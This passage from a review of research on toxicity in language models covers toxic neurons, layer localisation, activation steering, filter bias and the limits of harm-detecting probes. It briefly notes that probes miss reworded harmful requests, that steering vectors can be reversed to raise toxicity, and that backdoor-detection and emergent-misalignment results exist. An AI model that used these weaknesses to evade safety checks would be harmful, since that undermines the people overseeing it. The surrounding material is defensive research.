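The researchers then looked for toxic neurons in mGPT. Of the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to an English toxicity probe, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English openings. Many of these promote words for the same idea in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, German, Spanish and Russian. Most of the 36 were also active on toxic openings in other languages, and less active after the English training. When the researchers reduced the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity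 across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

This need not conflict with the finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because pushing a few neurons' activations far down changes them much more than DPO does. A small set of neurons can be a good place to intervene even if most of training's effect comes from other parts of the model.

Some of the 36 vectors track topics as much as toxicity. One promotes words for women and girls in many languages, and another promotes *allegations*, *criticism* and *Obama*. In RealToxicityPrompts, *woman* and *women* were likewise among the tokens most typical of toxic text. Suppressing a vector that promotes such words might also make a model write less about women.

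Training transferred best to languages related to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least to Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Toxicity fell more in languages where mGPT's activations could be used to match translated sentences to their English originals more accurately (correlation 0.73). So the toxic vectors are shared across languages only to the extent that the model represents those languages similarly.

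### Early layers or late layers?

The most systematic search for toxic layers is Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*. They studied five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and two ways of finding toxic layers:

- **Activation differences.** They averaged each layer's activations over 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts, subtracted one average from the other, and added up the absolute differences.
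- **Gradients.** They measured how strongly each layer's activations affect the model's certainty about the next token, and compared toxic with neutral texts.

The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts and from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases. The layers that stood out varied:

| Model | Method | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | activation differences | feed-forward layers 1–5, and again in the last layers |
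| Phi-2 | activation differences | early layers of both kinds, then late feed-forward layers |
| Gemma-2-2B | activation differences | early layers of both kinds, then late attention layers |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | gradients | layers 0–6, both kinds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | gradients | layers 19–23, both kinds |

Beniwal and Singh state in their abstract that models encode toxicity disproportionately in early feed-forward layers, but that this varies between architectures. The early feed-forward pattern fits Qwen2.5 well but not Llama-3.2-3B, where the signal is in late layers and equally present in attention. Their data better support their conclusion elsewhere in the paper that toxicity is hard to localise and is spread across feed-forward and attention layers. The table's results for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2-3B aren't directly comparable because they come from different methods, but those for TinyLlama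 and Llama-3.2-3B are, and they still differ.

Neither method isolates toxicity. Toxic sentences contain different words from neutral ones, and the earliest activations mostly reflect which words are present, so early layers will always show some difference between the two. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which can inflate the scores of late layers. Repeating the analysis with other pairs, such as ones that differ only in formality, would show how much of the pattern is specific to toxicity.

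The researchers then edited the weights of the selected layers to cancel the difference between toxic and neutral activations. In one comparison, they measured the share of outputs that the safety classifier PolyGuard judged unsafe. Editing feed-forward layers lowered this share by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, while editing attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. This is some evidence that feed-forward layers affect toxic output more directly than attention layers do, at least in these two models.

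These measurements are not very reliable, however. The attention edits were an improvement according to a second classifier, LlamaGuard. The two classifiers gave different results even for the unedited models. LlamaGuard labeled 0.4% of Gemma's outputs unsafe, while PolyGuard labeled 28.2%. Strong edits could also reduce the unsafe share to zero by breaking the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell to zero as perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 22 to over 9,000.

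Other studies point to middle or late layers. Duan and colleagues took 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and found the main direction of difference at each layer. In Qwen3, the directions at layers 21 and 22 promoted swear words, while those at the first and last layers did not. Duan and colleagues conclude that only some layers model toxicity well. But the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so the last layer's direction, which promotes official-sounding words such as *Conference*, *Broadcasting* and *Historic*, could promote vulgar words when reversed. The directions that promote swear words also promote *kinda* and *gotta*, so they seem to include some informality.

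Duan and colleagues also argue that all layers share the same toxic directions, because adding 100 times a middle-layer direction to the first or last layer's average activation made swear words its top words. This test could hardly fail. By the rules of multiplication,

unembedding × (activation + 100 × direction) = unembedding × activation + 100 × (unembedding × direction)

If the factor is large enough, the last term determines the top words regardless of what the layer represents. Directions at neighbouring layers have high cosine similarity, close to 1 in places, which is better evidence, but only for those layers.

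In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile the early and late findings. They traced which internal features produce a probe's toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B. The score rose most sharply at layer 22 of 26, but the traces for different prompts shared a core set of features that become active early and persist. Early layers may therefore detect the offensive words, and later layers may combine this information into a direction that a probe can read easily.

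Palit and colleagues also separated the features involved in reading toxicity from those involved in writing it. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its score from 103 to 41 and never changed the predicted next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and hardly affected the score. This separation makes sense for text such as a harassment report that quotes an insult, which the model should recognise without continuing in the same tone. Detecting and preventing toxicity may therefore work best at different layers.

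### A search that found no toxicity direction

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for a toxicity direction and did not find one. They studied concept cones, which are sets of directions where every direction, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights, changes the same behaviour. The method worked well, however, for the truth of simple statements. Removing a single direction reversed the model's answer every time in four of their five models, and 98.6% of the time in the fifth.

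In an appendix, they also tried to train a cone for toxicity, using ToxiGen's mostly indirect statements about minorities, but they did not find the valid direction they needed to start from. The mean difference between toxic and benign statements failed their test. After they removed it, the model no longer refused outright but still did not write toxic text. Removing a second direction, derived by comparing two models, made the output unintelligible.

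This is weak evidence against a toxicity direction. The test depended on models writing toxic text, so it could not separate whether a model can represent toxicity from whether it will produce it. The method also failed to find a cone for sentiment, even though earlier work had found that sentiment is represented linearly. The result does show that subtracting averages does not automatically give a usable toxicity direction, especially for text without obvious insults.

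### Open insults and veiled hostility

Open insults may be easier to capture with a direction than veiled hostility because a word such as *idiot* is strong evidence of toxicity almost wherever it occurs. A model can therefore detect many open insults by adding up evidence from single words, as a linear score does.

The usual methods favour words that are toxic on their own. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), for instance, labels a token as toxic if removing it lowers a classifier's toxicity score for the whole text by more than a set amount. That works for "You are an idiot". But in "You're surprisingly well-spoken for someone from there", no single word is insulting, so a direction based on these labels would probably miss the insult.

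Veiled hostility can depend on how the parts of a text combine. Take two invented remarks, "Thanks for all your help" and "You were no help at all", and suppose the earlier text shows whether the person helped:

| | The person helped | The person did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for all your help" | sincere | hostile (sarcastic) |
| "You were no help at all" | hostile (unfair) | a fair complaint |

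Suppose a linear score gives *a* points for the thanks, *b* for the complaint, *c* if the person helped and *d* if they didn't. To flag only the two hostile cases, a + d and b + c must both be above a threshold, and a + c and b + d must both be below it. But the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, so no choice of points works.

This limit applies only to the separate pieces of information. Layers are nonlinear, so a model can detect that a remark is sarcastic and then encode the result as a direction in a later layer. It is not yet known whether models do this for veiled hostility. If they do, a probe at a late layer could detect hostility that word lists and probes at early layers cannot.

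The available evidence is about how well models detect toxicity and doesn't show where they represent it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which toxicity classifiers did worse on ToxiGen's implicit hate than on explicit hate, and in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. *When to Invoke* (2026) notes that models judging implicit hate often rely on the mere mention of a demographic group. A linear score would be prone to the same error, because if hostility requires both a group and a demeaning claim, the group's name alone would move the score partway toward hostile.

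*Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) comes closer to testing the geometry of how models represent toxicity. Its method detects misbehaviour by slightly disturbing how a model encodes word positions, and it worked much better for hidden backdoors than for toxicity. Toxic and harmless texts also overlapped heavily along the main axes of variation, which the researchers take as a sign that models encode toxicity diffusely. But those axes capture only the largest differences among the texts, so models could still encode toxicity along a direction with less variation.

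Researchers could directly test whether a model represents open insults and veiled hostility along separate directions by training a probe on each, at every layer, and trying each probe on the other's data. If the insult probe failed on veiled hostility while the hostility probe succeeded on new examples of it, the two would have separate directions. If both probes failed on veiled hostility, the model might not represent it linearly.

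### Does toxic training text make toxicity easier to isolate?

How a model represents toxicity may also depend on how much toxic text it has read. Developers often filter such text out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that this makes toxicity harder to control, because a rare feature has to share directions with unrelated ones. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

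entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny artificial model with 12 features and only four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added more examples, the entanglement fell towards the level of the other features, about 0.8.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and each setting had two training runs. On average, probes on ToxiGen were only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean model, which saw no 4chan text. The 25% model also had more attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) with especially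 accurate probes. Among the 50 words closest to the best toxicity probe, about 11 were toxic in the 25% model and 6 in the clean one.

Steering made a bigger difference. The researchers shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity and scored the output with Perspective, from 0 to 100. The last column shows how badly each model predicted ordinary web text, where lower is better:

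| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model while barely worsening its predictions. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but worsened its predictions more. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and shrank with higher proportions. The 10% model was also less toxic after DPO, scoring 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 29.7 for the clean model.

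These results are good evidence that some toxic text can make a small model easier to correct, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers measured entanglement only in the artificial model, and a more accurate probe in Olmo does not by itself mean that toxicity shares its direction with fewer other features. 4chan posts also differ from filtered web text in being casual, argumentative and full of slang. Adding the same amount of casual but friendly forum text instead would show whether toxicity makes the difference.

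## Can contrasting pairs be used to make a model less toxic?

Contrasting pairs can make a model less toxic, at least by the usual measures. Steering with a direction derived from pairs of toxic and harmless sentences lowers automatic toxicity scores considerably. But a lower score could mean that the model uses fewer toxic words, expresses fewer hostile meanings, or is less disposed to hostility. There is good evidence that steering reduces toxic words, mixed evidence that it reduces hostile meanings, and very little evidence that it changes the model's disposition.

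### From word pairs to sentence pairs

*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on Park and colleagues' work on word pairs. If *king* and *queen* give a gender direction, then toxic text and otherwise similar harmless text should give a toxicity direction. *DESTEIN* uses whole sentences because a toxic sentence can be rewritten as a harmless one that keeps its topic and much of its meaning, whereas *idiot* has no harmless equivalent. Sentences also supply context, which can matter: *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", where a fixed vector for *idiot* would be misleading.

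For GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, the DeStein method works as follows:

1. The model writes 10,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers score them with Perspective and keep the 500 most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rephrases each one in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner".
3. The researchers keep pairs whose two sides are about equally likely according to the model. Otherwise the direction might partly reflect fluency. This is like matching the words in a word pair for frequency.
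4. They add a short cue to each text that marks it as toxic or non-toxic.
5. They run 20 random pairs through the model and average the differences separately for each attention head.

GPT-2 large has 36 layers with 20 heads each, so this gives 720 vectors. While the model writes, the output h of a head with vector z becomes

h + strength × probe accuracy × z

The strength is 0.38 for every head. The probe accuracy is the share of texts that a linear probe on that head correctly classifies as toxic or harmless, so heads where toxicity is easier to detect get a bigger push.

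The researchers tested this on 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. The average toxicity score of each opening's most toxic continuation fell from 0.557 to 0.203. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, a measure from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), fell from 57% to 6%. This measure is strict because even if each continuation independently had a 2% chance of being toxic, about 40% of openings would produce at least one. Perplexity, which here measures how surprising the text is to a slightly larger model, rose from 27 to 38. DExperts, the next best method at reducing toxicity, raised it to 74.

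DeStein also reduced the average highest toxicity of five larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, from 0.51–0.62 to 0.29–0.44. The largest model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, dropped from 55.7% to 53.0%.

### Which pairs work best?

Li and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on 100 openings:

| Version | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity |
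|---|---|---|
| Full method, 20 pairs | 0.203 | 39 |
| 5 pairs | 0.307 | 38 |
| 60 pairs | 0.213 | 43 |
| Unmatched toxic and harmless texts | 0.216 | 42 |
| Same weight for every head | 0.207 | 39 |
| Pairs from ParaDetox | 0.327 | 32 |

Matching the texts hardly mattered, as expected for an average of differences, and neither did weighting the heads by probe accuracy.

The source of the pairs mattered more. ParaDetox, which pairs each toxic sentence with three harmless rewrites by people, gave a worse direction than the model's own toxic sentences paired with GPT-4's rewrites. The ParaDetox direction also disturbed the text less, so it may simply have been weaker. But at a lower strength, the direction from the model's own sentences matched the ParaDetox direction's perplexity of 32 and still gave a lower toxicity, 0.270. Pairs based on a model's own toxic writing may be a better guide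 to how that model produces toxic text.

The pairs also differ in more than toxicity. GPT-4 was told to write respectful and positive text, so the direction probably includes some politeness and positive sentiment. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models as they wrote summaries and found that steering for toxicity also changed the sentiment. Steering towards positive sentiment occasionally made the model invent good news.

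### Choosing which heads to steer

DeStein steers every attention head. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer only 5 to 36 of roughly 1,000 heads, trying to choose the ones that cause toxic output. They select heads using the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. A head's state is necessary if the output would not have been toxic without it, and sufficient if imposing it would make a harmless output toxic.

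Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from recorded activations. In simplified notation, a head's score is

score = 1 ÷ (2σ²) × sum over texts of ( a² + 2 × a × s )

Here a is the head's contribution to a linear prediction of toxicity, s is the contribution of background factors, such as topic, that affect all heads, and σ² is the variance of the prediction's errors. A second network estimates the background factors. Heads score highly if they contribute a lot to the prediction, especially in the same direction as the background factors.

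The score comes only from observation, but the researchers also tested it by switching heads off. Switching off the 36 highest-scoring heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209. Switching off the 36 heads with the most accurate probes lowered it only to 0.239 and damaged fluency much more. The score therefore seems to pick better heads to switch off than probe accuracy does, but most of the toxicity remains with those heads off.

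To get pairs for indirect hostility, Wang and colleagues built ParaTox. They had Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, write a toxic and a polite paraphrase of sentences from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. They used ParaDetox as a third dataset. The table gives Detoxify scores, from 0 to 1, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | No steering | Steering the heads with the best probes | CausalDetox |
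|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ParaDetox | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

CausalDetox had the lowest toxicity score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though usually by a small margin. The abstract's "up to 5.34%" is a difference of 0.0534 on the 0–1 scale. On the larger Vicuna-13B, steering lowered toxicity by at most 4%, and one setting raised it slightly.

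The human evaluation is too small to support firm conclusions. Two of the researchers, who did not know which method had produced which text, rated outputs for 60 prompts. They judged 24% of outputs toxic without steering, 20.3% with probe-selected heads and 18.4% with CausalDetox. The difference between 24% and 18.4% is only three or four outputs, which could easily be chance. The percentages also don't quite fit the described design, because two yes-or-no ratings of each of 60 outputs can't average exactly 24.0%.

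The same raters scored fluency at 1.79 out of 2 with CausalDetox, compared with 1.89 without steering. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell from 51.4% to 46.7% at the main setting.

### One toxicity direction or several?

Swearing at a stranger and repeating a stereotype are different kinds of toxicity, so a single average direction may suit neither. CausalDetox therefore has a second version that builds a new direction for each prompt. It finds the k most similar examples and averages their differences, giving closer examples more weight:

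local direction = w₁ × d₁ + … + wₖ × dₖ

Each d is the difference between the harmless and toxic versions of one example, and the weights add up to 1. The method then mixes 75% of this local direction with 25% of the global one. The results for LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen, steering 36 heads, were:

| Direction | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Global | 0.183 | 13.0 |
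| Local, 256 examples | 0.173 | 14.8 |
| Local, 128 examples | 0.222 | 14.8 |
| Local, 64 examples | 0.236 | 15.9 |

The best local version barely beats the global direction, and its text is less fluent. If toxicity consisted of many unrelated directions, we might expect the closest examples to work best, but smaller sets did worse. Smaller sets are also noisier, so this isn't decisive. An equal mixture of the local and global directions, with 256 examples, scored 0.211, worse than the global direction alone. There is no obvious reason for that, so differences of a few hundredths may be mostly chance.

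A better argument for a shared direction is that vectors from one dataset also work on others. Vectors from ToxiGen lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity on Implicit Hate to 0.216, compared with 0.214 for vectors from Implicit Hate itself. On ParaDetox, the figures were 0.363 and 0.364. The three datasets therefore seem to share much of what lowers the Detoxify score. What they share could be hostility, negative sentiment or rudeness.

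In one of CausalDetox's controls, shuffling the harmless sides of the retrieved pairs removed nearly all the benefit. This is puzzling because the formula for the control weights every pair equally, so shuffling should leave the average unchanged. Perhaps the code differed from the published formula. CausalDetox concludes that the match between the two sides matters, but DeStein's unmatched texts worked almost as well as its matched ones, which suggests that matching is not crucial.

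### How reliable is steering?

Steering can backfire in many cases even when it helps on average. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

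Steering worked better when the differences between the two sides of each pair pointed in similar directions, and when the two sides separated clearly along the average difference. Researchers can check both before they steer. But vectors built from the same examples in different prompt formats had cosine similarities to each other as low as 0.07 and still worked about equally well, so a vector that steers successfully is not necessarily the model's only direction for that behaviour.

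These experiments did not cover toxic writing, so the one-third figure may not apply to it. DeStein and CausalDetox report averages, which don't show how many prompts got worse.

There is a mathematical reason to use a fixed vector despite these problems. In Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, a master's thesis at IIIT Hyderabad, the goal is to change toxic text's activations as little as possible while making them linearly indistinguishable from those of harmless text. This requires the two averages to match. If d is the step for a given text, then

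average of (length of d)² ≥ (length of the average d)²

The average step must equal the difference between the two averages, so the right-hand side is fixed. The two sides are equal only if every text gets the same step. Adding the mean difference is therefore the smallest change that meets the requirement, but it does not guarantee that any particular text becomes harmless.

Singh's formula shifts only the toxic activations. DeStein shifts harmless ones too, and perplexity rose by about 39% on both harmless and toxic prompts. Li and colleagues suggest adding a classifier that turns steering on only when needed. *GAPS* (2026) tested conditional steering of this kind on Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (1.7 billion), and found that it produced more fluent text than constant steering at the same level of toxicity.

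All these methods damage the model's output at high strength. When Wang and colleagues steered 72 heads in LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox and doubled the strength, toxicity fell from 0.323 to 0.011, but the fluency score fell from 1.28 to 0.45 out of 2, which means much of the text was incoherent. Beniwal and Singh's strongest weight edits also removed unsafe output by breaking the model. A toxicity score near zero is therefore weak evidence of success without a fluency score.

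### Fewer toxic words or fewer hostile meanings?

The measured success of steering also depends on the scorer. DeStein used Perspective both to choose its toxic sentences and to score the results. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this kind of circular evaluation because a method that learns to reproduce the scorer's mistakes gets a better score. They also note that a later version of Perspective ranked 37 language models differently from an earlier one.

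CausalDetox used Detoxify, which, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), Detoxify and Perspective ranked one set of steered outputs almost identically, which makes the choice between them less worrying. But both were trained on Jigsaw's labels, so they may miss the same things.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a different scorer, trained on ToxiGen, because Detoxify learned mostly from explicit toxicity. On this scorer, word filtering lowered Pythia-1B's average highest toxicity only from 0.548 to 0.450, while the paper's own method, which estimates how training examples influence toxic output, lowered it to 0.245. Indirect toxicity can therefore be reduced, but filtering words reduces it much less. CausalDetox's results on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate would be more convincing with a scorer like this.

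Systems that rewrite toxic sentences show the same gap between words and meanings:

- The 2025 shared task in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) counts only explicit toxicity and excludes sarcasm and coded hate speech. A system can win without dealing with either.
- One entry, *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), reliably removed swearing and direct insults but often failed on sarcasm and subtle stereotypes. In one sexual demand, it replaced a crude word with a more clinical one and left the demand in place.
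- In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.6 out of 100 for removing toxic words. A sentence-level classifier was still more likely to flag its rewrites, possibly because they kept the original's emotional intensity.

Steered models can also produce threats that get lower toxicity scores. For the opening "We will kill you the next time", one steered continuation in DeStein was "There will be a death sentence in the form of capital punishment". Its toxicity score was 0.323, compared with 0.782 for the unsteered continuation.

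In other examples, the meaning changes. Without steering, LLaMA-3-8B continued a sentence about illegal immigrants by accusing them of stealing jobs and committing crimes. With CausalDetox, it wrote that they come for better opportunities and contribute to the economy. This example was chosen to illustrate the method, so we don't know how typical it is. To find out, people would need to separately rate the hostile meaning and offensive wording of a large sample of continuations.

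### Steering towards each user's tolerance

People disagree about what is toxic, so a single setting will not suit everyone. In the bachelor's thesis *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Delft University of Technology), Diaconescu (2026) tried to adjust Llama-3.1-8B to individual users, using PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Diaconescu aimed to match the toxicity of each user's preferred reply, so the best result was sometimes more toxic than the model's default.

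Diaconescu first computed one shared direction from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. These pairs can differ in accuracy or helpfulness as well as toxicity. The personal version combined four directions:

user's direction = w₁ × toxicity + w₂ × identity attack + w₃ × profanity + w₄ × threat

Diaconescu computed the weights from each user's ratings or choices. Personal directions shifted the model towards the user's preferred reply in 55–60% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 54% for the shared direction. The standard error was about 3.6 percentage points, so the thesis does not show that personalisation helps.

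The shared direction did better on the main measure, the average gap between the toxicity of the model's reply and that of the preferred reply. At strength 0.6, the gap shrank from 0.0215 to 0.0164 (p = 0.007). This was the only result that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. At strength 2, the model got stuck repeating itself, and perplexity rose from about 8 to over 48,000.

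Individual cases varied a lot, even at a low strength of 0.3:

- For a question about why religious wars happen, steering lowered toxicity from 0.169 to 0.082, closer to the target of 0.044.
- For a question about comfortable shoes, it changed nothing.
- For a claim that assisted suicide should be illegal, the user preferred a reply with a toxicity of 0.163. Steering moved the model's reply from 0.118 to 0.047, further from the target, because the model hedged instead of engaging.

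### Is a steered model less disposed to hostility?

Steering can make a model's output less toxic, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns when the steering stops. In the 4chan experiments by Li and colleagues, the model with 10% 4chan text in its training data was more toxic than the clean model by default but less toxic with weak steering. A prompt alone also lowered its toxicity on ToxiGen from 49.5 to 29.1. A model's output under steering is therefore a poor guide to its default behaviour. Diaconescu also warns that anyone able to add a steering vector could reverse its sign and make the model more toxic.

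Erasing the model's knowledge of toxicity would be more permanent, but Singh points out that a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce toxic text more often.

Fine-tuning can make a model less toxic even without steering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 heads in LLaMA-3-8B to concentrate information about toxicity in them, and toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 0.250 to 0.220. This is a small improvement on one kind of prompt. Such improvements may also be easy to reverse, because the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 remained after preference training and could become active again.

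None of these studies tested the model's disposition, which would require looking for hostility that neither the pairs nor the scorer covers, such as deliberately bad advice in polite words.

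## What do these findings mean for safety?

Measures of politeness and toxicity describe a text's tone, but safety depends mostly on its effects. Tone and harm are correlated, so a measure of tone can appear to measure harm until someone tests it on text where the two differ. Such tests have exposed problems in harm detectors, toxicity filters and friendly chatbots. There is also some evidence that training a model on crude or harmful text changes more than its tone.

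### Detecting harmful requests

One way to detect harmful requests is to train a probe on a model's activations. This takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, and the reported accuracy is often close to 100%. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what such probes learn, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

Each probe was trained on ordinary instructions and one collection of harmful requests. The probes classified over 98% of new examples from the same sources correctly, but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. They recognised 79–95% of ordinary instructions from a new source, so their main failure was missing harmful requests. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sources, so high accuracy there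 does not require understanding harm.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had evidently learned to associate certain phrasing with harm. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a program.

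As with unbalanced word pairs, the cause is a difference in phrasing, since the harmful and ordinary requests came from different collections. The probes reached 94–98% accuracy even at the first layer, where activations contain little context. Adding harmless requests that look like harmful ones to the training data might help, much as reversed pairs help balance a word list.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the models, when asked directly whether requests were harmful, were right 96.5–100% of the time on four collections. This suggests that the models contain information about harm that the probes fail to use. But the four collections did not include the harmless look-alikes, so the models' direct answers may also depend partly on phrasing. Asking the model also takes an extra run, which reduces the computation saved by using a probe.

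A single-author post on an online forum reports a related problem with a direction built from short phrases. The post derives a direction in nine models from the differences between 15 pairs of refusal and compliance phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". It then scores 80 sentences that are either harmful or harmless in content and either imperative ("Write a guide to candles") or declarative ("Candles are made of wax") in form. The post calls this difference in form "register", but it has nothing to do with formality.

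The author measured the influence of each factor with partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The average was 0.64 for sentence form and 0.08 for harmful content, so the refusal direction mostly tracked form. This is a reason not to use it as a harm detector. The result is weaker evidence about whether models represent harm, because the phrase pairs contrast refusing with agreeing and contain nothing harmful.

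Another direction, computed from 20 pairs that differed only in content, still tracked form (0.61) far more than content (0.006). But this direction was the first principal component of the differences, and the standard method for computing it starts by subtracting their average, which would remove what the harmful sides have in common. The plain average of the differences would be a fairer test.

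### Filtering toxic text

Toxicity filters also respond to wording, and this can silence people who have said nothing hostile. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on common Twitter datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem was the human labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Reclaimed slurs cause similar errors, as in the studies of Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues cite. The 2019 figure is not a good estimate of the bias in current filters because it comes from older classifiers.

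One possible cause is the informality that a toxicity direction can pick up from casual toxic text. Suppose a filter computes

score = hostility + 0.3 × informality

In a made-up example, a friendly post in a casual dialect has a hostility of 0 and an informality of 2, and it scores 0.6. A formal insult with a hostility of 0.5 and an informality of 0 scores 0.5. Any threshold low enough to flag the insult would also flag the friendly post. Steering a model away from the same direction would make its writing more formal as well as less hostile.

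Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If 5% of harmless comments are in a dialect, and a filter wrongly flags 20% of those but only 2% of the rest, its overall false alarm rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

An overall false alarm rate can look acceptable even when speakers of one dialect face ten times the rate of everyone else. Developers therefore need to measure error rates separately for each group and to test on harmless sentences that contain slang, swearing and reclaimed words.

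Researchers now often use language models instead of dedicated filters to judge text, but language models can penalise style too. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a model fine-tuned to swear. Another language model rated its answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values, and gave a crude but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault a 10.

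The author then switched to a different grader and told it to ignore swearing and judge only the substance. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. An answer that swore at a bored user while offering to help still scored 0. Telling a grader to ignore tone is therefore not enough to ensure that it does. These results cover only swearing, and the author planned to repeat the experiment with African American English and autistic speech patterns.

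### Certifying a detector's answers

A toxicity detector is also unreliable if replacing one insult with another changes its answer. Checking every version of a sentence quickly becomes impossible. With ten possible substitutes for each of 20 words, there are 10²⁰ combinations. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, avoid this by proving that no combination of listed substitutes can change the answer. Their method has four steps:

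1. Train word vectors so that related toxic words lie close together and unrelated words lie further apart.
2. Freeze these vectors and train a small detector that uses them.
3. For each test sentence, find the largest ε for which the detector's answer provably stays the same when every coordinate of every word's vector moves by up to ε.
4. Find δ, the largest difference in any coordinate between a word in the sentence and one of its listed substitutes. If δ ≤ ε, the sentence gets a certificate.

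For example, suppose δ is 0.02 and the answer provably stays the same up to an ε of 0.03. Every combination of substitutes then lies inside the safe region, so there is no need to test them one by one.

Researchers usually use word pairs to find a direction, but the first step uses them to shrink the differences between the paired words. In a parallel experiment on gender bias, Chen and colleagues took pairs such as *man* and *woman* from Bolukbasi and colleagues' work and trained the vectors to make those differences very small, so that swapping the words would hardly affect the model.

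The toxicity detector was right on 95% of the test texts, and the proof method certified half of the sentences it was checked on. The other half may still be safe, because the method overestimates how much the output can vary and so can fail on a safe sentence. This problem gets worse as models get deeper. In the gender experiment, the method certified 90% of sentences for a model with eight layers but only 12% for one with ten, although both models were 88% accurate. The toxicity detector had only three layers, so the method is far from able to certify large language models.

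A certificate guarantees only that the detector's answer stays the same under every listed substitution, so a wrong answer can also be certified. For example, the detector might wrongly flag a harmless sentence in dialect and keep flagging it after each substitution. The proof also does not help with civil-sounding hate, which may contain no toxic word to replace.

### Does warmth make a model less truthful?

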